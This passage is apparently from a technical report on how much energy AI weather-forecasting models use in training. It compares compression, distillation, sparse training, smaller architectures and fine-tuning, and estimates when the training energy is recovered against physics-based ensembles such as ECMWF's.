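The true break-even point is probably higher. Without the need to copy parameters back and forth, Aurora's fp32 run might have used about 2.5 times as much energy as its fp16 run, the ratio for Pangu-Weather. The saving would then be 8.25 Wh per forecast and the break-even point about 456,000 forecasts. Aurora's released software also does most of its arithmetic in 16 bits by default, so users with a larger GPU may already have much of the saving. The pretraining estimate includes only the GPUs, at 70% of their rated power, and is for the original Aurora, whereas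 Siegert ran version 1.5.

Compression can't realistically save as much energy as it took to train Pangu-Weather. Siegert used only the model's 24-hour network, which took an estimated 15,483 kWh to train. Compression cuts the energy used per forecast by 60%, but a forecast already uses so little that this saves only 0.41 Wh. At that rate, it would take 38 million forecasts to match the training energy.

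Converting a model to fp16 is still useful. It takes no retraining, so a user saves energy from the first forecast, and it lets people run Aurora on a much cheaper GPU. The break-even figure shows only that the saving is small compared with the energy used in training.

### Distillation: another training run

In distillation, the original network is the teacher and the new one is the student. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes a simple version that adjusts the student to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. The student is usually smaller, but it can also be a network of the same size that needs fewer passes to produce an answer.

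Yang, Briant and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Distillation for Efficient Weather Ensembles*, distilled the one-degree version of GenCast into a faster student model. GenCast needs 39 passes through the network for each 12-hour forecast step. The student has the same design and starts from GenCast's parameters, but needs only one pass per step.

The student has to reproduce a range of possible forecasts, not just the most likely one. If training rewarded only accuracy, every student forecast would drift towards the average and the ensemble would lose its spread. Yang, Briant and colleagues therefore used a measure of distance between two sets of forecasts:

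**distance = average gap between teacher and student forecasts − ½ × average gap between pairs of student forecasts**

The second term lowers the distance when the student's forecasts differ from one another. Another term compares the student's average forecast with ERA5, so the student can correct some of the teacher's mistakes. In ten-day forecasts from 12 start dates, the student matched or beat GenCast on the main measures. Two existing distillation methods produced ensembles with too little spread.

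The paper doesn't report how much energy the distillation took, but its settings allow an estimate of the computing. Training ran for 20,000 steps on four H100s, with four examples per step. For each example, the teacher made 24 forecasts of 39 passes each, and the student made 24 forecasts of one pass each. If a student forecast with its backward pass costs as much as three forward passes, the totals are:

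Teacher: 80,000 × 24 × 39 = 74.9 million passes

Student: 80,000 × 24 × 3 = 5.8 million passes

Running the teacher therefore took 93% of the computing. The total was about 81 million passes, or 42% of the 192 million that GenCast's own training on the one-degree grid took by the same count (2 million updates × 32 examples × 3). The 81 million passes used roughly 150 to 560 kWh, given the wide range of energy estimates for GenCast.

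Distillation still breaks even much sooner than fp16 does for Aurora. It saves 38 passes per forecast step, and a ten-day forecast has 20 steps, so about 106,000 forecasts make up for the distillation run. A centre running a 50-member ensemble every six hours would reach that number in a year and a half. This counts only the distillation, not the training of GenCast, which any student depends on. Storing the teacher's forecasts and reusing them might greatly reduce the compute needed for distillation.

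### Compression during training

A method saves training energy only if it cuts the work of the training run itself. In *Less Tokens, Better Forecasts* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues did this for a transformer that divides the weather map into 16,200 patches. The first two and last two of its 12 layers process every patch. The middle eight process a random quarter of the patches, and the rest skip those layers unchanged. The random selection changes each time, and the forecast still covers the whole map.

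This made training on a one-degree grid 2.46 times as fast on 16 AMD MI250X GPUs and cut peak memory from 49 to 20 gigabytes. If power draw stayed the same, it would use 59% less energy, but the team reports only time and memory. Both versions already trained in bf16, so these savings are in addition to any from mixed precision.

The speed-up is about what we would expect from the reduced computation. With a quarter of the patches, the eight middle layers do a quarter of the work on individual patches and a sixteenth of the comparisons between patches. Depending on which kind of work dominates, the whole network should run 2 to 2.67 times as fast. On a quarter-degree grid, Wang, Zhang and colleagues report a speed-up of 3.18, which is harder to explain because they used larger patches, keeping the number of patches at 16,200. Lower memory use may have helped.

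The sparse version also made better forecasts. Its error in the height of the 500-hectopascal surface five days ahead was 78 metres, compared with 89 for the full version. Both are weak forecasts, since FourCastNet's error in Siegert's tests was about 92 metres after ten days. These test networks have only 14 million parameters, and skipping computations may be easier in a network that isn't using its capacity well. Someone would have to try the sparse method on a model as good as Aurora to find out.

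Another form of sparse training keeps most of the parameters at zero from the start. Many programs only simulate this by masking a full set of parameters, so the GPU still does all the multiplications. *Beyond Masked Sparsity* (2026) presents software that stores only the remaining parameters and their positions, and measures the energy used to train one large layer. With 99% of the parameters removed, training was 17 times as fast as with a mask and used about a twelfth of the energy, so the GPU must have drawn about 40% more power. With a mask, energy use stayed almost the same however many parameters were zero. The test covered a single layer for 100 steps, so it can't show whether a weather model could learn with so few parameters.

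Gradients can also be compressed. GPUs send less data if they exchange gradients in a shorter format or exchange only the largest ones. No one seems to have published energy measurements of this for weather models. In the BEAST run on 16 GPUs, communication probably took less than a quarter of the GPUs' energy, and some of that traffic wasn't gradients, which gives a rough ceiling on the energy this could save.

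### Compressing the weather data

Weather data also take energy to store, and compressing them can help during training because the GPUs spend less time waiting for data. Lossless compression shrinks a file by removing repetition, and the original numbers can be recovered exactly. It works poorly on raw weather data because the last digits of each number look random.

Those digits are usually meaningless. Near 288 kelvins, neighbouring fp32 numbers are 0.00003 degrees apart, and nobody knows the air temperature nearly that precisely. Error-bounded compression takes advantage of this to make files smaller, changing any value by up to a limit the user sets, such as 0.1 degrees.

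Choosing a sensible limit for hundreds of variables is difficult. Klöwer and colleagues (2021), in *Compressing atmospheric data into its real information content*, proposed a way to calculate how much precision each variable needs. They compared each bit of a number with the same bit at the neighbouring grid point. Because weather varies smoothly, bits that carry information tend to match their neighbours more often than by chance. Bits that don't are probably noise, so the software sets them to zero, and lossless compression can then store the long runs of zeros in very little space.

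Klöwer and colleagues found that most variables in data from Europe's Copernicus atmosphere service had fewer than seven bits of real information per value. They made the files 17 times smaller than in 64 bits, or about 8.5 times smaller than in 32 bits, while keeping 99% of the information.

As a rule of thumb, storing a terabyte of data for a year emits about 10 kg of CO2e, though the real figure depends on the equipment, the number of copies and the local grid. At that rate, one copy of a 100-terabyte ERA5 training set emits about 1,000 kg a year, compared with an estimated 1,600 kg for pretraining Aurora on an average grid. If ERA5 compressed as well as the Copernicus data, storage emissions would fall to about 120 kg a year. Unpacking the files takes some processor time, and a team would need to check that a model trained on the rounded data forecasts just as well.

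Archives of climate simulations are much larger. At the same rate, storing CMIP6's 28 petabytes would cause about 280 tonnes of emissions a year. Colfescu and colleagues put the operational footprint of the eight institutions that reported complete data for CMIP6 at 1,692 tonnes, about as much as six years of storage for the whole archive. A climate emulator could replace only the variables it covers, whereas compression keeps all of them. Many climate files already use lossless compression, so the remaining saving would be smaller than a factor of 8.5.

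## U-Cast, ASTRA and a redesigned Pangu-Weather: training smaller models

Redesigning a weather model can save far more training energy than lowering its numerical precision. ASTRA, an ensemble model by Choi and Hong, forecasts as well as GenCast on the same quarter-degree grid. Its training used an estimated 220 kWh, compared with 520 to 1,900 kWh for GenCast and 42,000 kWh for FourCastNet 3, which is about 190 times as much as ASTRA. The largest saving measured for mixed precision on Frontier and Portage was a factor of about five, and that was for solving equations.

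ASTRA trains in bf16, but a number format can't explain a gap that large. The format may explain very little of the gap, because Choi and Hong found that FourCastNet 3 takes as long to make a forecast in bf16 as in TF32.

### Budgets in V100-days

*U-Cast* (Rühling Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu, 2026) describes another ensemble model that takes little compute to train. It works on a 1.5-degree grid, as does ArchesWeatherGen, which, like GenCast, needs repeated passes for each forecast step. To compare training on different chips, Choi and Hong converted every training budget to days of work on one V100. The energy column is a new estimate that assumes the chips each team actually used drew 70% of their rated power, and it includes only the chips' energy use.

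| Model | Grid | Published budget | V100-days | Energy (kWh) | V100-days per million grid points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Cast | 1.5° | 8.2 H200-days | 41 | 96 | 1,400 |
| U-Cast, set of four | 1.5° | 11.8 H200-days | 59 | 140 | 2,000 |
| ArchesWeatherGen | 1.5° | 45 V100-days | 45 | 230 | 1,500 |
| ASTRA | 0.25° | 449.3 H200-hours | 94 | 220 | 90 |
| GenCast | 0.25° | 160 TPU v5-days | 960 | 520 to 1,900 | 920 |
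| FourCastNet 3 | 0.25° | 3,413 H100-days and 320 A100-days | 14,293 | 42,000 | 14,000 |

The conversion to V100-days counts an A100 as two V100s, an H100 as four, an H200 as five and a TPU v5 as six. These ratios don't account for power draw, and an H200 uses less than half as much energy as a V100 for the same work. ArchesWeatherGen's training therefore comes to half as many V100-days as ASTRA's, although the two used about the same energy.

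ASTRA's published saving over GenCast, a factor of 10.3, depends on the TPU ratio, which is the least certain of the ratios. Rühling Cachay and colleagues give it for the TPU v5e, while GenCast's developers specify only "TPUv5". In peak 16-bit arithmetic, a v5e is slower than an A100 (197 trillion operations a second against 312 trillion), which would make it equivalent to little more than one V100. But GenCast's documentation indicates that the model runs about three times as fast on a TPU as on an H100, which would make the TPU equivalent to twelve V100s. ASTRA's saving could therefore be anywhere from twofold to twentyfold. The comparison with FourCastNet 3 is more certain because both models trained on Nvidia chips.

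Even on a single type of GPU, training time is an imperfect measure of energy use. In *Performance-Carbon Trade-Offs across Architectural Biases in Shear Flow Forecasting*, Wilson, Christensen and Selvan (2025) trained seven networks to predict a simulated fluid whose layers slide past each other. All had between 17.5 and 19.3 million parameters and ran on one A40 GPU. Their training emissions ranged from 0.80 to 5.89 kg. They were all calculated with the same carbon intensity, so energy use ranged from 1.8 to 13 kWh, and average power from 0.45 to 0.70 kW. The shortest run took 3.6 hours but used 40% more energy than one that took 4.0 hours. That shortest run also produced the best forecasts, using less than a fifth of the energy of the network that used the most.

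### Comparing skill on the same grid

ASTRA's comparison with GenCast is unusually fair, although ASTRA had one more year of training data. Choi and Hong scored both models on the same grid for every start date in 2020. They used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which falls when an ensemble's members are more accurate or differ more from one another. Averaged over five upper-air variables and ten days, both models beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by 7.1%. The difference between ASTRA and GenCast was not statistically significant on 85% of combinations of variable and lead time. The WeatherBench 2 team also scored ASTRA's forecasts, on a 1.5-degree grid, and found a lower CRPS than GenCast's on 513 of 600 combinations.

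U-Cast usually takes 8.2 H200-days to train, and the resulting model is slightly worse than GenCast in the published examples for large-scale pressure patterns. At three days, for instance, its CRPS is 55.2, compared with GenCast's 54.3. To match GenCast overall, Rühling Cachay and colleagues combined four versions of U-Cast, and the combination beat GenCast by 0.21% on average. Training the combination takes 11.8 H200-days, so that is the figure to compare with GenCast's training compute.

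They also compared the models at 1.5 degrees, after averaging GenCast's quarter-degree forecasts onto the coarser grid. They consider this conservative, because the finer grid gives GenCast an advantage in variables such as temperature near the ground. That's true of the scores, but the test doesn't measure the local detail that averaging removes from GenCast's forecasts and that U-Cast doesn't produce. U-Cast's low energy use is therefore a real saving only for someone who needs large-scale patterns and can do without local wind.

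Dividing by the number of grid points overcorrects for this, because training compute doesn't have to rise in proportion to the number of points. By that measure, U-Cast takes more compute to train than GenCast. Rühling Cachay and colleagues also trained a one-degree U-Cast, which has 2.2 times as many points and took 1.8 times as much GPU time. If that trend continued, a quarter-degree version would take about 115 H200-days, six times as much as ASTRA. Two measurements are a weak basis for a trend, and a team could reduce the compute by doing most of the training on a coarse grid, as GenCast's developers did.

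U-Cast still appears to take much less energy to train than ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS when both are compared at one-degree resolution. The one-degree version of U-Cast took 15 H200-days, or about 175 kWh, while the one-degree stage of AIFS-CRPS took 256 H100-days, or about 3,000 kWh. Nobody has published a comparison of their skill at that resolution, so it isn't clear how much of this seventeenfold gap would remain if the models were equally skilful.

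### How ASTRA and U-Cast keep training short

ASTRA is a large model, with 3.0 billion parameters, about 80 times as many as GraphCast. But 1.8 billion of them (61%) act on its coarsest internal grid, which has only 1,035 points, so this level does just 12% of the arithmetic. The finest level covers a million points with 2 million parameters, using convolutions that combine each point with its near neighbours.

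Distant regions exchange information on the one- and two-degree grids through a method called Kantorovich Attention. It divides the map into tiles, and each tile selects eight others to receive information from and eight to send it to. Comparing every point on those grids with every other would multiply the whole network's arithmetic by 4.6. In a test with narrower networks, Kantorovich Attention reached a given CRPS in 16 H200-hours, 58% less GPU time than the 38 H200-hours needed by a network that compared all points on the two-degree grid, though each version was run only once.

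Most of ASTRA's advantage over FourCastNet 3 probably comes from making fewer forecasts during training. Its two stages generated about 1.6 million forecast steps, compared with 53 million passes for FourCastNet 3. GPU utilisation contributed little, since by a rough count the first stage ran at about 100 trillion operations a second per GPU, or 10% of the 16-bit peak.

Choi and Hong also avoided long forecast chains. They trained ASTRA on chains of two steps, whereas FourCastNet 3 used up to eight. The training software feeds ASTRA's predictions and the matching ERA5 maps separately into a frozen copy of the network, then trains ASTRA to reduce the difference between the two sets of internal results. The model learns to avoid errors that would affect later steps without generating those steps. Each update takes 23% longer, but the method improved CRPS by 3.0% at equal training time.

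U-Cast uses an ordinary U-Net with 895 million parameters and saves energy mainly through the order of its training. It is first trained to make a single forecast, which takes 100 passes through the data and 7 H200-days. It is then trained to make an ensemble, which takes 8 passes and 1.2 H200-days. This second stage uses two forecasts per example, compared with 16 for FourCastNet 3. The forecasts differ because dropout randomly switches off a tenth of the network's internal values each time.

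Rühling Cachay and colleagues tested this order by using the same 8.2 H200-days for ensemble training from the start, which made the CRPS for temperature 12 hours ahead about 3% worse. The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, mattered more. With the common AdamW instead of the newer Muon, the CRPS for large-scale pressure patterns was up to 15% worse one to three days ahead. The researchers think AdamW could match Muon with much longer ensemble training, but that would cancel the saving in compute.

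Part of U-Cast's low cost comes from leaving out multi-step training. That may be why its forecasts become unstable after about 20 days.

### Three changes to Pangu-Weather

Changes to an existing design can also save energy, but much less. *Architectural insights into and training methodology optimization of Pangu-Weather* (To, Quinting and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt Huawei's model and tested changes on its reduced version, Pangu-Weather-Lite, using six-hourly data from 2008 to 2018. The table compares the original Lite design with two of the alternatives.

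| Version | Parameters (millions) | Lowest validation error | Passes through the data to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Lite | 44.6 | 0.143 | 360 |
| Simpler position bias | 24.3 | 0.143 | 300 |
| Two-dimensional attention | 57.2 | 0.148 | 263 |

Pangu-Weather compares points both vertically and horizontally. The two-dimensional version treats the pressure levels as separate variables and compares points only horizontally, which To and colleagues say cuts computation by 20 to 30%. They widened the network to compensate, so it has more parameters than the original. Its error in the table is about 3% higher, so that run isn't a saving at equal skill. With smaller batches, however, the two-dimensional version reached lower errors than the original in fewer passes.

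The position bias is a large set of learned numbers that adjusts attention according to latitude and height. To and colleagues replaced it with one that depends only on the distance between points. They report that this made the model nearly 40% smaller, although the counts in the table imply 46%. Removing these parameters saves memory but little arithmetic, because the network only looks them up and adds them. But the smaller model reached the same error in 17% fewer passes, which could save about that much energy if the result holds in repeated runs.

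Finally, To and colleagues changed how they trained the two-dimensional version. Every version had improved slowly at first and then suddenly faster. To shorten the slow phase, they varied the weight of each variable in the training error over a cycle of 100 passes, and the model converged 30% faster.

Together, two-dimensional attention and the new schedule would cut computation by roughly 40 to 50%. That could save 24,000 to 32,000 kWh of the estimated 62,000 used to train Pangu-Weather, but nobody has shown that the changes work at full size. The team's full-size copy of the original design produced worse forecasts than Huawei's, probably in part because it was trained on six-hourly instead of hourly data. *Development of a Data-driven weather forecasting system over India with Pangu-Weather architecture* (2025) cites the study as showing that three-dimensional attention and the position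 bias don't influence performance, but a test on the Lite version can't establish that for the full-size model.

### Adapting a trained model

A weather centre can avoid most of the training by starting from a model that another group has already trained. Subich (2024), in *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis*, adapted GraphCast to Canada's maps of current weather, which differ systematically from ERA5. Training on two and a half years of these maps took 224 hours on four A100s, or 37.4 GPU-days. The adapted model beat both the Canadian physics-based forecast and the unmodified GraphCast.

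The size of this saving depends on the unit. Subich used 4% as many processor-days as GraphCast's original training, which would be 3% as much compute under the speed ratios used for U-Cast. The estimated energy share is higher, at 9% (250 kWh compared with 2,890 kWh), because an A100's rated power is about twice that of the TPU v4 used for GraphCast.

Most of that energy went into training on long forecasts. Two- and three-day forecasts made up 14% of the examples but took 64% of the time, while single-step training used 64% of the examples and 15% of the time. A 12-step update took 21 times as long as a single-step one because the intermediate results didn't fit in the GPU's 40 gigabytes and spilled into slower main memory. GPUs with more memory would probably have used less energy.

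Fine-tuning can also add variables that the original model never predicted. *Finetuning a Weather Foundation Model with Lightweight Decoders for Unseen Physical Processes* (2025) keeps Aurora's parameters fixed and trains only small decoders, which convert its internal representations into rainfall, evaporation, runoff and soil moisture. Dainelli and colleagues report that this took half the training time of fine-tuning the whole model. Accuracy was nearly the same for potential evaporation but clearly worse for soil moisture, which depends on land processes that Aurora never learned. The method therefore saves energy at similar accuracy only for variables closely related to those Aurora was originally trained on.

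Bailie, Mukkavilli and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Graph Networks for Accurate Weather Forecasting via Lightweight Training*, reused parts of trained graph networks in a new design. They trained it with one pass through the data instead of 100 to 200, and reported using about a hundredth of the GPU time. As with distillation, that figure excludes the training of the original networks.

Bailie and colleagues list 0.044 kWh for "GraphCast" in a table captioned as training cost, but their text describes the figures as coming from one year of evaluation. Their GraphCast is also a small re-creation on a grid of 2,048 points, about 500 times fewer than the original. The figure may be wrong even for this small model, because the listed running time of 0.032 hours implies an average power of 1.4 kW, more than three times the rating of the single A100 they used. Using the figure as the original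 GraphCast's training energy would underestimate it by a factor of about 66,000.

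## A year of forecasts: whether the training energy is recovered

A model recovers its training energy once its forecasts have saved that much electricity compared with the forecasts they replace. Rieutord, Mignon and colleagues (2026), in *Energy and carbon footprint considerations for data-driven weather forecasting models*, estimated from published figures that AI models consume 21 to 1,273 times less energy than a physics-based model over one year of use, including training. By their estimate, training takes considerably more energy than one physics-based forecast, but the savings on later forecasts soon make up for it. They draw this conclusion only for low-resolution forecasts.

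The top of that range is 60 times the bottom. Some of the spread presumably comes from large differences in training energy between models, but the number of forecasts can matter just as much.

### FourCastNet with its training included

In the paper that introduced FourCastNet in 2022, Pathak, Kurth and colleagues estimated that the model uses 12,000 to 24,000 times less energy per forecast than the IFS, not counting the energy used in training. The estimate is based on 100 one-day forecasts. The IFS, on an 18-kilometre grid, would need 271 megajoules (75 kWh) to produce them at the rated power of its processors. FourCastNet took seven seconds on one server with four A100s, which draws at most 1 kW. The factor of 12,000 is for a hypothetical 18-kilometre FourCastNet that would take 22 seconds. The factor of 24,000 is for the real 30-kilometre model, although the paper's energy figures imply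 34,000 to 39,000.

According to the same paper, training FourCastNet took about as much energy as one ten-day, 50-member IFS ensemble, which works out at 376 kWh. The table adds this to the energy for a year of ten-day forecasts made four times a day, using the factor of 12,000 for each forecast.

| Forecasts | IFS (kWh) | FourCastNet inference (kWh) | FourCastNet training (kWh) | IFS ÷ FourCastNet |
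|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 11,000 | 0.9 | 376 | 29 |
| 50-member ensemble | 550,000 | 45 | 376 | 1,300 |

Both rows use the same model and training and differ only in the number of forecasts. The two ratios are close to the ends of the range that Rieutord and colleagues found, but that may be a coincidence, since their range covers several models.

### Training's share of the total

Colfescu and colleagues spread the training energy of three models over 1,460 forecasts, or one year at four a day. This adds 2.0 kWh per forecast for GraphCast, 42 kWh for Pangu-Weather and 0.025 kWh for Keisler's model. Training makes up more than 99% of each model's combined training and inference energy.

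The result for GraphCast is easy to check. The model makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one TPU v4, so a five-day forecast takes at most half a minute:

0.192 kW × 0.7 × 30 s ÷ 3,600 s per hour = 0.0011 kWh

A year of these forecasts uses 1.6 kWh, compared with an estimated 2,890 kWh for training, so training accounts for 99.9% of the total. The forecast figure leaves out the host server and cooling, but training's share would stay above 99% even if each forecast used ten times as much energy.

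The share falls when the same training is used for more forecasts, as the next table shows. Every row covers a year with four forecast times a day.

| Use | Inference (kWh) | Training's share |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast, single five-day forecasts | 1.6 | 99.9% |
| GraphCast, 50 members | 80 | 97% |
| GraphCast, 50 members at each of 100 centres | 8,000 | 26% |
| GenCast, 50 members, five days | 440 | 54% |
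| GenCast, 50 members, 15 days | 1,300 | 28% |

Training accounts for a much smaller share of GenCast's energy use because each forecast takes many passes through the network. One 15-day ensemble member takes about eight minutes on a TPU v5, so 50 members take 6.7 hours on one chip. The chip's power draw is unknown, but it cancels out when calculating the shares if training and inference use the same kind of chip.

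The figure of more than 99% therefore applies to a single centre that makes one forecast at a time with a fast model. It would be a poor guide to a diffusion ensemble or to a model that many centres download. In AI more generally, inference often uses more energy than training. Siegert cites an estimate that inference took about three-fifths of the energy Google used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021.

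Training accounts for a high share of GraphCast's energy use mainly because its forecasts use so little. A high share therefore doesn't mean that training wastes energy. Whether the training energy is recovered depends on how much electricity the physics-based forecast would have used.

### Five days of the ECMWF ensemble

ECMWF is the best real case because it runs both kinds of model. Its AIFS ensemble has been operational since July 2025 and makes forecasts with about a thousand times less energy than the physics-based system, according to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026). That figure excludes training.

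ECMWF hasn't published the energy use of its physics-based ensemble in a form that allows a direct comparison, but a rough estimate is possible. Colfescu and colleagues cite a running time of 52 minutes on 64 servers for one 15-day forecast on the 9-kilometre grid. Each server has 128 processor cores and might plausibly draw 0.5 kW:

64 × 0.5 kW × 52/60 h = 27.7 kWh

*WeatherBench 2* (2023) describes the ensemble as 50 members plus a control forecast, run twice a day. Those 102 daily forecasts use about 2,800 kWh, or a little over a million kWh a year.

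Training AIFS-CRPS, the ensemble version of AIFS, took an estimated 13,500 kWh. If it replaced the physics-based ensemble, it would save that much energy in five days. By the same estimate, training GraphCast took as much energy as running the physics-based ensemble for one day, and training Pangu-Weather took as much as running it for 22 days. In its first year, the AIFS ensemble would use about 1,000 kWh for forecasts and 13,500 kWh for training. The physics-based ensemble would therefore use about 70 times as much energy that year, compared with about 1,000 times as much when training is excluded.

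The assumed 0.5 kW per server could easily be wrong by a third or more, but that would change the result by only a few days. The running time of AIFS also supports the estimate. A 15-day forecast should take just under four minutes on an A100 and use about 0.018 kWh. That is 1,600 times less than 27.7 kWh, which is reasonably close to the published factor of a thousand.

However, ECMWF runs the AIFS ensemble in parallel with the physics-based one and hasn't replaced it. The five days are based on a saving that the centre could make but hasn't, and its electricity use has gone up by the energy of AIFS. Some uses of AI forecasts require both systems. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) pulls a 50-member IFS ensemble towards forecasts from AIFS, which could improve the forecasts but can't save the energy of the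 IFS run.

### Replacing a coarser or faster physics-based model

The comparison so far is between an AI model with a grid of about 28 kilometres and a physics-based model with a 9-kilometre grid. The finer grid needs far more arithmetic and shorter time steps. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) notes that the IFS advances 450 seconds at a time, so it needs 48 steps for a six-hour forecast, while an AI model needs one.

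Pathak, Kurth and colleagues estimate that doubling the resolution of a physics-based model multiplies its computing by nearly 12, or 2 to the power of 3.5. By that rule, an IFS with a 28-kilometre grid would need about a fiftieth of the computing. Siegert mentions a similar case, Google's NeuralGCM, which combines physics with neural networks. Its developers attribute savings of three to five orders of magnitude to a grid 8 to 40 times coarser than those of the IFS and other detailed models. The same rule gives savings of about 1,400 to 400,000 times for that range, so the coarser grid alone could explain nearly all of the savings.

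Hardware also accounts for part of the gap. AI models run on GPUs, while many physics-based models still run on CPUs. MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, moved its ICON model to GPUs and made it 5.5 times as fast, chip for chip, without changing the numerical methods. Siegert cites a similar factor of 6.4 for another version of ICON. A GPU usually draws more power than the CPU it replaces, so the energy saving is probably smaller than the speed-up.

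The next table shows how long the AIFS ensemble would take to recover its training energy if it replaced four versions of the physics-based ensemble. The table treats the 5.5-fold speed-up as a 5.5-fold energy saving, which is the most favourable assumption for the physics-based model.

| Physics-based ensemble replaced | Energy per 15-day forecast (kWh) | Time to recover 13,500 kWh |
|---|---|---|
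| 9 km, ordinary processors | 27.7 | 5 days |
| 9 km, GPUs | 5.0 | 27 days |
| 28 km, ordinary processors | 0.52 | 9 months |
| 28 km, GPUs | 0.095 | over 5 years |

The last row is a severe test, and it is unfair in one respect, because a 28-kilometre IFS would make worse forecasts than the 9-kilometre version, which the best AI models already match on many scores. The first two rows are therefore the right comparison for someone who needs large-scale pressure patterns.

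For other users, the AI forecast may not fully replace the physics-based one. The original FourCastNet predicts 20 variables on five levels, whereas the IFS has more than 150 variables on more than 50 levels. FourCastNet also underestimated the most extreme rainfall by about 35% on the measure its developers used, compared with about 15% for the IFS. Newer AI models cover more variables and are more accurate, but AIFS has only 13 levels in the atmosphere, while the IFS has 137. A centre that needs the missing output has to keep running the physics-based model, so it saves no energy to offset the training.

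### The physics that AI models still need

Every forecast starts from an estimate of the current weather. Weather centres make this estimate by data assimilation, which corrects a short physics-based forecast with new observations. Lang and colleagues note that AI models rely on these physics-based starting conditions for real-time forecasts. The AIFS ensemble also needs slightly different starting conditions for each member, which ECMWF makes partly by running an ensemble of data assimilations.

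Preparing the starting conditions takes the same energy whichever model makes the forecast. Counting it doesn't change how many kilowatt-hours an AI model saves, but it makes the saving a smaller share of the total. In an invented example, a centre uses 100 units of energy for its physics-based forecasts and 25 for the starting conditions. An AI model that makes the forecasts with a thousandth of the energy cuts the total from 125 units to 25.1, or about a fifth. Developers are working on AI models that learn directly from observations, which might eventually remove some of the remaining energy use.

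The supercomputing energy used to produce ERA5 is harder to allocate. Most of these models would have had nothing to learn from without ERA5, so it seems wrong to attribute none of that energy to them. But climate researchers had many other uses for ERA5, and ECMWF would almost certainly have produced it anyway. Colfescu and colleagues recommend dividing shared energy use of this kind among all the applications that benefit, without counting any of it twice. ERA5 has thousands of users, so one weather model's share could be small. A larger share would be easier to justify if a centre produced a reanalysis mainly to train AI models.

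### Failed runs and experiments

Nobody has published a full account of the training runs that came before the final one for a leading weather model, so the best evidence on how much energy these earlier runs add comes from language models.

In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) tracked the computing behind Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The final runs took 1.49 million GPU-hours. Development, including failed runs and tests of different settings and training data, took another 6.85 million. It made up 82.2% of the GPU-hours and 80.9% of the GPU energy. An earlier study of simpler models by Morrison and other colleagues had found a share of about 50%.

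Denain and Wu (2026) reached a similar result from company finances in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai published their research computing budgets when they went public, and Denain and Wu compared those with the estimated cost of training the models each company released. For OpenAI, they used an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, a research group they work with that studies trends in AI. That estimate drew on reports of OpenAI's total computing expenses in 2024.

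| Developer or model | Measured in | Final runs' share | Total ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier study by Morrison and others | Computing | about 50% | 2 |
| Olmo 3, pretraining only | GPU-hours | 31.5% | 3.2 |
| MiniMax | Spending | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Olmo 3, all stages | GPU-hours | 17.8% | 5.6 |
| Z.ai | Spending | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Spending | 9.6% | 10.4 |

The company figures are the least suitable for weather models because they measure money rather than energy and cover all research computing, including basic research and models the companies never released. Olmo 3's pretraining is a closer match. Most of Olmo 3's experiments went into later stages, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, and each of those stages needed its own tests. A weather model typically has only two or three stages, so a factor of 2 to 3 seems more reasonable than 10, though a small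 team training models that need little compute may well run proportionally more experiments.

Compared with the 9-kilometre ensemble, the AIFS ensemble would recover its training energy within months even if it needed ten times the energy of its final run. Suppose it needed 3.2 times as much. The final run's 13,500 kWh also leaves out the rest of the server and other computing equipment, which Morrison and colleagues cover by multiplying GPU power by 1.74. With both corrections, the total is about 75,000 kWh, which the model would recover in 27 days. With OpenAI's factor of 10.4 instead of 3.2, it would take about three months. Compared with a 28-kilometre model on GPUs, however, recovering 75,000 kWh would take 30 years, far longer than anyone would use the model.

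Developing the physics-based model also takes energy. Colfescu and colleagues point out that such models need tuning and test runs before they make useful forecasts, and researchers have been developing the IFS for decades. Nobody has added up the energy this development has used. A comparison that counts every failed run of an AI model but only the daily forecasts of the IFS would be biased against the AI model.

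### Retraining and hardware

A one-year calculation assumes that the model is used for only a year. GraphCast's training adds 2.0 kWh to each of the year's 1,460 forecasts, but it would add only 0.4 kWh if a centre used the model for five years. The lower figure is optimistic because centres update their models as new data and better designs appear. ECMWF has already released a second version of its single-forecast AIFS. An update that starts from the previous parameters may need only a fraction of the original energy. Subich's adaptation of GraphCast to Canadian data took about 9% of the estimated energy of GraphCast's original training.

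Morrison and colleagues estimate that embodied carbon accounts for 172 of Olmo 3's 4,251 tonnes of CO2e, or 4%. They assign 0.013 kg to each GPU-hour, or about 456 kg per GPU over four years. That is nearly three times Nvidia's figure of 164 kg for an H100. They call their estimate a rough approximation because manufacturers don't publish complete data.

At 0.013 kg per hour, the hardware adds about 360 kg over the AIFS ensemble's 27,648 GPU-hours of training. The Texas grid where the Allen Institute trained Olmo 3 emits 332 grams per kilowatt-hour. On that grid, the electricity for the AIFS training would emit 4,500 kg, and hardware would account for 7% of the total. On a grid that emits 20 grams per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would emit 270 kg, and hardware would account for more than half. If Nvidia's hardware figure were used instead, spread over the same four years, the hardware's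 share on the 20-gram grid would be about a third.

Hardware can also account for a large share of a physics-based model's emissions. Colfescu and colleagues cite a study of kilometre-scale climate simulations in which embodied emissions raised the total by a factor of about 1.6. Counting embodied emissions would probably favour the AI model in a comparison of daily forecasts, because an IFS forecast occupies 64 servers for most of an hour, while an AIFS forecast occupies one GPU for a few minutes. Switching to the AI model would cut a centre's embodied emissions only if the centre then bought a smaller supercomputer or kept its existing one for longer.

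### Where the savings from single precision went

Lower energy per forecast doesn't guarantee lower total use. One example is ECMWF's switch of the IFS from 64-bit to 32-bit arithmetic on 11 May 2021, described in its *Forecast upgrade innovates on single precision and ensemble resolution*. The switch freed about 40% of the computing power with a negligible effect on forecasts. A few calculations and all of the data assimilation stayed in 64 bits.

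ECMWF used the freed computing power to raise the number of vertical levels in the ensemble from 91 to 137. If computing rises in proportion to the number of levels, the new ensemble needed this much of the original amount:

0.60 × 137/91 = 0.90

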